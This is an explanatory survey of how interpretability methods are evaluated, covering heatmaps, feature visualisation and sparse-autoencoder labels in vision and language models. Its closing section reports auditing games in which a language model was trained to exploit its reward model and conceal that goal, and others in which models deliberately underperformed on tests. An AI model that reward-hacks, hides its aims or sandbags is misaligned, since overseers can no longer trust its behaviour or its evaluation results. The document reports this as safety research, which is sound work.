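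Highlighting parts of an image can help people classify it even when the highlighting doesn't come from the model. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues had people classify photographs with only selected parts visible. Some parts were selected using attribution methods, and others using where earlier viewers had looked or what they had marked as important. For some types of image, the parts chosen by an attribution method were as useful as those chosen by people. Eye movements contain no information about a network's calculations, so their usefulness as a guide cannot show that anyone understands the network.

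Senoner and colleagues showed that adding a heatmap can improve performance, but a comparison of a score with a score plus heatmap can't tell us why. An experiment to find out would need at least four randomly assigned groups, all with the same AI answers:

| Group | Useful location | Information about this output |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | No | Answer only |
| Answer and the model's heatmap | If the model looks in the right place | Yes, if the heatmap is faithful |
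| Answer and a similar-looking patch placed by a radiologist | Yes | Answer only |
| Answer and a heatmap from another patient | No | Answer only |

The radiologist's patches should be about as accurate as the model's heatmaps, with deliberate errors if necessary. If the groups shown these patches and heatmaps found equally many lesions, and more than the other two groups, the benefit would come from the locations marked. If the heatmap from another patient helped just as much, the benefit would come from something else, such as greater trust in a good AI. Müller and colleagues cite two earlier studies of ordinary image classification in which people did equally well whether the maps highlighted relevant or irrelevant areas.

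Measuring understanding would require a separate test. The researchers could train one model to rely on the lesion and another to rely on a chest drain, then choose X-rays for which both give the same answers. After working with one of the models, participants would see new X-rays and predict how that model's score would change if someone edited out the drain. Faithful heatmaps for the second model would highlight the drain instead of the lesion, so they should help participants predict the score but make it harder for them to diagnose the patient. Participants who had only learned to look at bright areas would do badly at both tasks.

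The diagnostic part would also need many more wrong AI outputs than the five in each of Senoner and colleagues' experiments. With only five, a heatmap that helped radiologists catch one more mistake in every ten would raise the average radiologist's score by just half an image.

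## Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation aims to show what a single unit inside the network, often called a neuron, responds to in images generally, whereas a heatmap explains one output for one image. A program creates a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible, and people look at it to work out what the unit detects. In convolutional networks, the unit is usually a whole filter, and its activation is the average over all positions in the image.

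### Making the picture

The program starts with random noise. It calculates the gradient for every pixel, as for a gradient map, then adjusts each pixel a little in the direction that raises the unit's activation. It then repeats the process. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps for each picture.

Without any constraint, this mostly produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. One remedy is to maximise

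a(x) − λ · V(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, V(x) is a penalty such as the total difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also shifted, rotated and rescaled the picture slightly at each step, which suppresses patterns that work only in one exact position.

The penalty affects what the viewer sees. Suppose a unit multiplies six pixels in a row by 3, −1, 3, −3, 1 and −3 and adds the results. Each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Alternating white and black pixels give the highest activation, 7, but brightness changes five times, so with λ = 1 the score is 2. Three white pixels followed by three black ones give an activation of 5 and a score of 4, the best possible. The program would therefore show a clean edge, although the unit responds more strongly to stripes.

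Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that such pictures are causal evidence, since everything in them is there because it raised the activation. This is not quite true when there is a penalty. In the example, the second pixel lowers the activation and is white only because of the penalty.

*Feature Visualization* shows typical results from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network trained on ImageNet. One unit's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the program made several pictures at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. The real images that activated it included one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

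A simpler way to study a unit is to search a dataset for the images that activate it most. These images are natural, and the researcher can also look at ones that activate the unit less strongly. But many things occur together in real images. If a unit's strongest images all show dogs' faces, the researcher cannot tell from them whether it responds to the whole face or only to the eyes. The main argument for synthetic pictures is that they can separate what activates the unit from what merely appears alongside it.

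### Choosing the image that activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn from synthetic pictures and from real images. Ten participants saw pairs of photographs, one of which activated a unit in InceptionV1 very strongly and the other very weakly. They had to pick the one that activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For reference, they saw either synthetic or real examples of what activated the unit most and least.

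Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with real images. Without examples, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with real images than with synthetic pictures, and answered correctly almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. When people saw only one example, they were correct 65% of the time with a synthetic picture and 73% with a real one.

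Synthetic pictures are therefore informative, but people did better with real images, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. The task may have favoured real images, because matching photographs with other photographs does not require knowing what the unit responds to. If the examples all show dogs on grass, people can choose another dog on grass without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass.

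### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that requires this knowledge. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part. The square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, again with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

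Each of five groups had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk. The group with synthetic pictures averaged 68%, and the group without examples averaged 60%. The other three groups saw real images, a mixture of real and synthetic images, or real images with everything blurred except the decisive patch. They scored between 66% and 67%, which was not significantly different from the group with synthetic pictures.

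People did better than chance without examples because networks often respond to the most obvious object. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would be right about 63% of the time. All the examples therefore helped only a little, and synthetic pictures had no clear advantage in the kind of task they were supposed to suit best. Lack of effort is an unlikely cause, since the paper's two first authors took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the participants.

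The averages hide large differences between units. People did very well on a few, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were near chance on many others. The squares were also a fixed size, so they could not always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a version of this test with units from the output layers of three networks. Results with the method from *Feature Visualization* did not differ significantly from those in the control condition. Units in a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches, were significantly harder to interpret than units in the two convolutional networks.

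### Larger and more accurate networks

Networks with more units might be easier to understand, because each unit could specialise in one thing. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. Participants again chose between a strongly and a weakly activating photograph, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

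People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were real images. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were not easier to interpret. People did slightly worse on the two newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic pictures helped people less than real images did in every network for which the researchers tested both.

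The 80% accuracy depended on using the most extreme test images. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme ones, taking the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile, still above almost all others. Accuracy fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, but could say little about its response to the rest.

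In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in the task. They replaced the most strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored no better than chance, but 62 people scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50, and 46 scored 53.6% for a vision transformer. The most weakly activating examples were still on the screen, so people could rule out the test image that resembled them.

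The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 and about 26 points, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the transformer's lower baseline left more room for improvement. Participants achieved about 57% of the possible improvement for both networks (23 of 40 points and 26.4 of 46.4). The control experiment therefore shows that raw scores are hard to compare, but not that the transformer is easier to interpret.

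### Pictures unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour

These experiments used ordinary networks, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that the visualisations no longer showed what the units respond to, while the networks' behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. They could make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa, or make all 512 units in a layer produce nearly identical pictures. ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7% with one type of alteration and did not change with the other. An auditor inspecting somebody else's model therefore cannot rely on these pictures alone.

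Such tampering may be rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, such as "cat". If the picture made for the cat unit shows what the network looks for in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for the picture and those for photographs of the same class, and put it on a scale:

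similarity = (r_picture − r_different) ÷ (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the picture is processed like another photograph of a cat, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to the cat photographs than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza is.

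The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. A picture may still correctly show something that activates the cat unit, even if real cats activate it in another way, but people usually want to know how real cats activate it. The test covers only the class units of one network and one visualisation method.

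Results from another network support this. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested ResNet50 on pictures made for its class units with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The network assigned only 21.3% of them to the intended class. Their new method makes pictures that produce activations similar to those of real images in several layers, and the network assigned 99.9% of these to the intended class.

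People also found the new pictures easier to recognise. In a study with 58 participants, people rated them higher and described them in words closer to the correct class. This is good evidence of plausibility, but the resemblance is unsurprising because the program had photographs of the class to imitate. Görgün and colleagues report that their method also did best in a separate multiple-choice test.

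### What the strongest image cannot reveal

Geirhos and colleagues prove that there is also a limit to what people can learn from even a perfect visualisation. Suppose someone knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly. If they guess the midpoint of those two activations for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or a correct answer to whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

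Two units that each look at two pixels illustrate the problem:

unit A = 0.9 × left pixel + 0.1 × right pixel

unit B = 0.1 × left pixel + 0.9 × right pixel

Units A and B both have an activation of 0 when the pixels are black and 1 when they are white, so their visualisations are identical and cannot show which unit is which. But when only the left pixel is white, unit A has an activation of 0.9 and unit B has an activation of 0.1.

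Like the theorem about SHAP, this theorem describes the worst case. It does not apply to someone who also sees images that activate the unit moderately, or who knows how the unit works. It also does not rule out predicting a unit's response to extreme images, which participants in the choice task could often do. But their near-chance results with slightly less extreme images suggest that the limit also matters for ordinary networks.

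Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a conclusion, and combining them with other evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues combined them with several experiments on units that seemed to detect curves. They drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated photographs until one unit stopped responding and the unit for the next angle started. They also built similar detectors by setting the weights by hand. These experiments provide much stronger evidence than a picture of a curve, but take far more work.

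### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, have no single meaning. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations separately show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues conclude that it does not detect something common to all three.

Superposition is the likely reason a neuron responds to unrelated features. The network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, four neurons can represent six features if each feature sets a different pair of neurons to 1. Each neuron then responds to three features, but when one feature is present, the activations of its pair add up to 2, and those of any other pair add up to at most 1. This works as long as the features rarely appear together.

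A unit's top few images can hide other things it responds to. Suppose a unit activates at 10 for 300 cat faces and at 8 for 300 cars. The nine strongest images will all show cats, although the unit responds to cars as often. A synthetic picture may also show only a cat, because the program that makes it maximises the activation. Making several different pictures can reveal the cars, but *Feature Visualization* warns that forcing the pictures to differ can also introduce irrelevant details.

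The test with extreme photographs has the same limitation. Someone who believes that this unit detects only cats will get every answer right if the strongly activating test image is always a cat. Less extreme test images would include cars, which may partly explain why accuracy fell so much. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that their harder test was fair because each unit's activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak for the strongest images. But a unit that responds to both cats and cars could also show this smooth decline, since its activations for the two can overlap.

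If single units are ambiguous, combinations of units may be clearer. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found combinations by clustering the activations in an early layer of a ResNet50. They computed an index of how similar the five images that produced the strongest responses were to one another, and the combinations scored higher than single units. However, the index would also give a high score to the unit that responds more strongly to cats than to cars, because it uses only the top five images. The combinations also did better in a simulated choice task with less extreme images. This result is more convincing, although a program made the choices instead of people.

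Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to look for such combinations. A description of a unit or combination, however it was found, needs testing on more than the images that activate it most strongly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the labelling cost of such testing about 30-fold by using importance sampling to choose which images to show human raters.

### Tests on current vision models

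Colin and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find internal features in six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four were general-purpose models. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone.

For each internal feature, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine real images that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it was active. Some then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words, and a program measured how well the description fitted the images. Participants could not do either task by ruling out wrong answers, because neither offered a set of answers to choose from. The analysis included 377 people.

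| Model | Pointing score (chance = 50) | Fit of description (chance = 0.19) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, larger | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| Supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

All four general-purpose models scored lower than the supervised model of the same size. This may be partly because the researchers chose the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, which is the kind of task supervised models are trained for.

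The paper also concludes that a model's ability and its interpretability are unrelated, because the correlations between them were not significant. With only six models, this is weak evidence. The correlation between pointing scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48. More accurate models may really have lower pointing scores, or the correlation may be a coincidence.

People did better on models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas (a correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score). In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units and found no reliable link of this kind. Both results can be true, since the first comes from comparing whole models and the second from comparing single units. However, six models are too few to establish that concentrated features cause better understanding.

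Every participant saw synthetic pictures, real images and heatmaps together, so the scores do not show what the synthetic pictures contributed. The combined display can create unjustified confidence. Participants were most confident when they described DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest pointing score and the second-lowest description score.

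## Labelled features inside language models

Colin and colleagues found the internal features of their vision transformers with sparse autoencoders, a technique first developed for language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. Single units in these lists are often as ambiguous as the one that responded to both cats and cars. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few internal features from a large set. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine, so researchers use one language model to label the features and another to check the labels.

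### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes superposition. A list of activations x is a sum of feature directions, with many more directions than there are numbers in x:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

For any one token, nearly all the amounts aⱼ are zero. The SAE has to work out the directions and the amounts from the activations alone. It has two parts:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

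decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder calculates how active each internal feature is (zⱼ). The decoder multiplies each of these numbers by the feature's direction, which is column j of W_dec, and adds up the results to reconstruct x. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

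In a made-up example, two units have activations (3, 4) and the SAE's decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activations perfectly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third direction, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours using the third feature alone. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k highest feature activations for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

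In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, using 500 million tokens. The SAEs turned each list of 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time in the main comparisons. The reconstructions captured 85% of the variation in the activations.

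An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations, built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four SAE designs they tested captured about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK, for example, found three. TopK, the fourth design, found 99.9% of the directions, but only 43% when some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice. In that case, the other three designs found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

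### From activating texts to a label

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers test whether the features make sense. Korznikov and colleagues followed a common procedure:

1. Pick 200 internal features at random, leaving out those that are almost never active.
2. For each one, give a language model (GPT-4o-mini) up to 15 texts that activate it most, and ask for a short label.
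3. Collect 50 other texts that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random texts that do not.
4. Give a second copy of the language model the label and these 100 texts, and ask which ones activate the feature.

The label score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5.

In an invented example with eight test texts, the texts that activate a feature most are "Submit your essay by Friday", "The sale ends on Sunday" and "She must reply before Monday". The language model labels the feature "deadlines", but the feature responds to the names of weekdays.

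| Test text (invented) | Feature active? | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Return the form by Friday. | Yes | Yes |
| Bids close on Monday at noon. | Yes | Yes |
| You have until Thursday to appeal. | Yes | Yes |
| It rained all Tuesday. | Yes | No |
| The soup needs more salt. | No | No |
| Copper conducts electricity well. | No | No |
| He tuned the old piano. | No | No |
| Her flight landed early. | No | No |

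Seven of the eight predictions are correct, so the wrong label scores 0.875. The four inactive texts do not expose the mistake because they have nothing to do with deadlines or weekdays. A near miss, such as "The rent is due in an hour", would be much more informative because, according to the label, this text should activate the feature, but it does not.

Real features can also stay inactive on texts that fit their label. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts that activated features in TopK SAEs for GPT-2, and checked whether the same features were active on the paraphrases. Common features almost always stayed active. Rare features, active between 0.5 and 5% of the time, stayed active in 65% of cases in a small SAE and 58.5% in a larger one that also allowed more features to be active at once.

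Most of the decline came from allowing more features to be active, not from the size of the set. When the limit on active features rose from 32 to 128, the average for rare features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. At the higher limit, many features score close to the cut-off, so a slight change in wording can push one below it. Some of these losses may be legitimate, since a feature that detects a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word. But a reader who knows only the label cannot tell which paraphrases will switch the feature off.

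### A language model in place of the reader

The labelling test is a forward simulation in which a language model replaces the human participant. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, it is a functionally-grounded evaluation, because no person has to understand anything. A language model may correctly apply a technical label that means nothing to the user. The two copies of GPT-4o-mini may also agree on what a vague label covers where people would disagree.

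Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, object that such scores can be biased and are hard to reproduce. They propose a test without a language-model judge, which compares the features' activations on 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair on a single subject. The test still relies on a language model for its material, because GPT-4.1 wrote the stories. An SAE scores higher if some feature differs strongly within a pair or stands out for the subject. The test's ranking of 48 SAEs had a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking by label score. This figure is somewhat optimistic because they tuned their formula to agree with the label scores, and it cannot show that either measure tracks human understanding.

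The label score is fairly stable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the test five times on one SAE and got an average of 0.839. He estimates that two single scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. He could not test whether SAEs with higher label scores had found truer features, because artificial activations have no texts to label.

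### Autoencoders with random parts

If these tests reward an SAE for learning meaningful features, they should give much lower scores to one that could not learn properly. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such baselines:

- **Fixed decoder:** The feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Nearly fixed decoder:** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
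- **Fixed encoder:** The weights that determine which texts activate a feature are random. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

They report that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (a label score of 0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

Probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story. A program picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. It then uses that feature to train a simple classifier, for which a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

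Causal editing tests whether editing the features changes one fact and leaves others alone. For example, the program replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the language model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

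The three main comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each test. The table shows all three comparisons for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Variation captured | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
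| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The fixed decoder came close on probing with one feature but did much worse at editing, and the reverse was true of the nearly fixed decoder. Across two language models and two SAE designs, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The result is still a problem for the tests, because a researcher could not have told from a probing score of 0.69 alone that all the feature directions were random.

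Some of the agreement between the random and trained SAEs on causal editing comes from the language model Llama-3-8B, where their scores were close mainly because even the trained SAEs could edit very little. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves every other fact but never changes the target. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53 on this model. One baseline scored 0.49 even though it had failed completely, capturing none of the variation and performing at chance on probing.

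### How random directions get readable labels

A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. Two of the three "random" baselines have a trained encoder, so their high label scores are less surprising. The score of 0.87 is for the baseline with a nearly fixed decoder (Korznikov and colleagues also give it as 0.88).

That decoder can also learn more than its name implies. If r is the random starting direction, the decoder can move to

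d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. In 2,304 dimensions, a random r typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 to the direction of any given concept. Training can therefore point u almost exactly at the concept, which gives d a similarity of about 0.6 to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an exact match with a given concept is practically impossible, and conclude that the decoder cannot align with meaningful features beyond chance. But their calculation does not rule out this partial match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still leaves room for a similarity of about 0.31. Probing with one feature then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

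The fixed encoder is the fairest test of the label score because the weights that matter for the label are random. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so most random features did not get good labels. Some could because the language model itself is trained and tends to give related texts similar activations. Each random feature measures activations along an arbitrary line, and its threshold keeps only the tokens at one end. Those tokens often have something in common, which comes from how the language model organised the texts rather than from the SAE.

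Searching a large number of features also inflates the probing results. The program picks the best match for each concept from 73,728 features, and some will match by accident. This does not inflate the average label score, which comes from 200 features chosen at random.

Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the same three baselines and report the gap on each test.

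### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable features show that a language model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they fully trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the values in each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

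For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 features. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and had to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, but on the smallest, the trained version scored higher. In a control, the trained model received fresh random numbers for every token, so even the same word had a different input each time. Scores then fell close to chance, so the language model could not successfully label just any feature.

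The control points to the likely reason for the high scores. In an ordinary random network, the word "Friday" enters as the same list of numbers every time. The SAE can devote a feature to that list, and the label "the word Friday" will predict its activity almost perfectly. Random layers do not destroy this structure. If x is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

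Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + aₘ(Wfₘ)

The directions change, but the amount of each stays the same, and most amounts are still zero. Real networks also contain steps such as ReLU, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with such steps preserved sparse structure and sometimes increased it. They leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

They did find a difference between the trained and random models that the label scores missed. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity over different tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and higher if its activity is spread over many. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed lower in the random models. A feature can therefore get a high label score because it is trivial.

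According to a comment on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several SAE researchers accepted these results but attributed them partly to the labelling procedure. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Comparing features with human annotations

Other tests can clearly separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, replaced the language model's labels with descriptions that people had already attached to photographs, such as "striped belly" for a bird. For each description, their program looks for features that are active on the right photographs and measures the match with

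F₁ = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Several features can share a description, for example if one responds to stripes and another to bellies. The program therefore adds features one at a time, up to three in the main experiments, and stops when adding another no longer improves the match.

A good match could still come from something that merely accompanies striped bellies, so the team also used an image generator to change one attribute at a time. The features matched to the new attribute should switch on and those matched to the old one should switch off:

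score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Suppose the generator turns solid bellies into striped ones in 100 photographs. If the "striped" features switch on in 60 and off in 5, their average change is +0.55. If the "solid" features switch off in 40 and on in 5, their average change is −0.35. The score is 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90.

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, on photographs of birds and of everyday scenes. Trained SAEs had clearly higher F₁ matches, and the score for edited photographs was almost zero without training. Three established measures did not separate the conditions reliably. One of them, a measure of whether similar images remain similar after the SAE has rewritten their activations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

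This is good evidence that training an SAE produces features closer to human concepts, but it does not refute Korznikov and colleagues. No part of the untrained SAE had been trained, whereas at least one part of each of their baselines had. The experiments also used the image models CLIP and DINOv2, and no SAE had more than 4,096 features. Size matters because a larger untrained SAE matches more descriptions by accident, which is why the team subtracts its score when comparing sizes. Even a perfectly clear feature gets no credit if the annotators had no description for it.

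Chanin's audit comes closest to a direct reply for language models. It cites the random-baseline result and examines the tests one by one. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and checked whether better SAEs got better scores. Probing passed this check reasonably well. Another test measures how well deleting features removes a learned bias, such as associating doctors with men. At its standard setting, this test ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

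However, Chanin supports the broader complaint about the tests. When he trained four similar SAEs on Gemma-2-2B three times each, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four, and the label score was not one of them. He recommends a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

### Do readable features steer a model better?

Researchers also use internal features to change what a language model writes. To steer it towards cake, for example, they add the direction of a "cake" feature to the activations:

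new x = x + α · m · v

Here v is the feature's direction in the decoder, m is a typical size for the feature (such as its highest activation), and α sets the steering strength. A label is based on when the encoder activates the feature, but steering uses the decoder's direction, so a good label does not guarantee that steering will work.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the two abilities in 90 SAEs, which covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They calculated each SAE's label score from 1,000 features and tried to steer with 100. A language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is

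3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A text rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a single rating of zero makes the whole score zero. This prevents a text that just repeats "cake" from doing well.

The SAEs with higher label scores tended to steer better, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's rank correlation 0.298, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the higher label score in a random pair steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if label scores and steering were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among those with many active features.

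Testing what a feature does is a much better guide to steering a model than reading the feature's label. Many readable features hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also selected features by amplifying each one and measuring how much this changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Steering with the selected features raised the average score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328 and at least doubled the scores on the other two models.

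They report that the correlation with interpretability vanished after this selection (−0.07). But this figure is the correlation between label scores and the percentage improvement in steering, not the steering score itself. An SAE that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain, which could hide a remaining link between label scores and steering. They also compared averages for whole SAEs, so the study does not show whether features with better labels steer better within one SAE.

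Besides steering a model, SAE features could help classifiers detect concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this with data that were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. According to Chanin's summary, ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations did better. Readable features may still help people who don't know in advance what to look for, such as auditors searching a model for hidden behaviours.

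### What a high label score supports

A high label score supports only the claim that a language model given the label can usually tell texts that activate the feature from random texts that don't. Stronger claims need further tests.

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature is active whenever a text fits the label | Near misses and paraphrases |
| Training the SAE was necessary to find it | The same score for SAEs with random parts |
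| The language model learned the concept | An SAE trained on a random language model |
| The language model uses the concept | Changing the feature and observing the output |
| The label helps people understand the model | People predicting the model's behaviour with and without the label |

For the invented "deadlines" feature, a few near misses would be enough to correct the label to "weekdays". The corrected label would predict the feature's activity perfectly, but even a random network can have a feature for each weekday. To test whether the language model uses the feature, one could switch it off and ask the model which day follows Thursday. If the answer stayed the same, the feature would not be necessary for that question, though the model might hold the same information elsewhere.

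## Finding planted behaviours in language models

A readable label for an internal feature helps an auditor only if it leads to a correct conclusion about the language model. Auditing games test whether labels do this. One team trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators use tools to find it without knowing what it is. The first team planted the behaviour, so it can check the investigators' conclusion. Researchers call such altered models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals.

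### Games with human investigators

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave four teams of people a language model with a hidden goal. The model had learned to exploit its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). One successful technique was to check which features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were active (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026).

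With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so comparing two tools would take many teams for each. People can also do badly at such games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of three or four people up to 160 person-hours to find which of five models were deliberately underperforming in tests. The team classified only one model correctly and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be underperforming.

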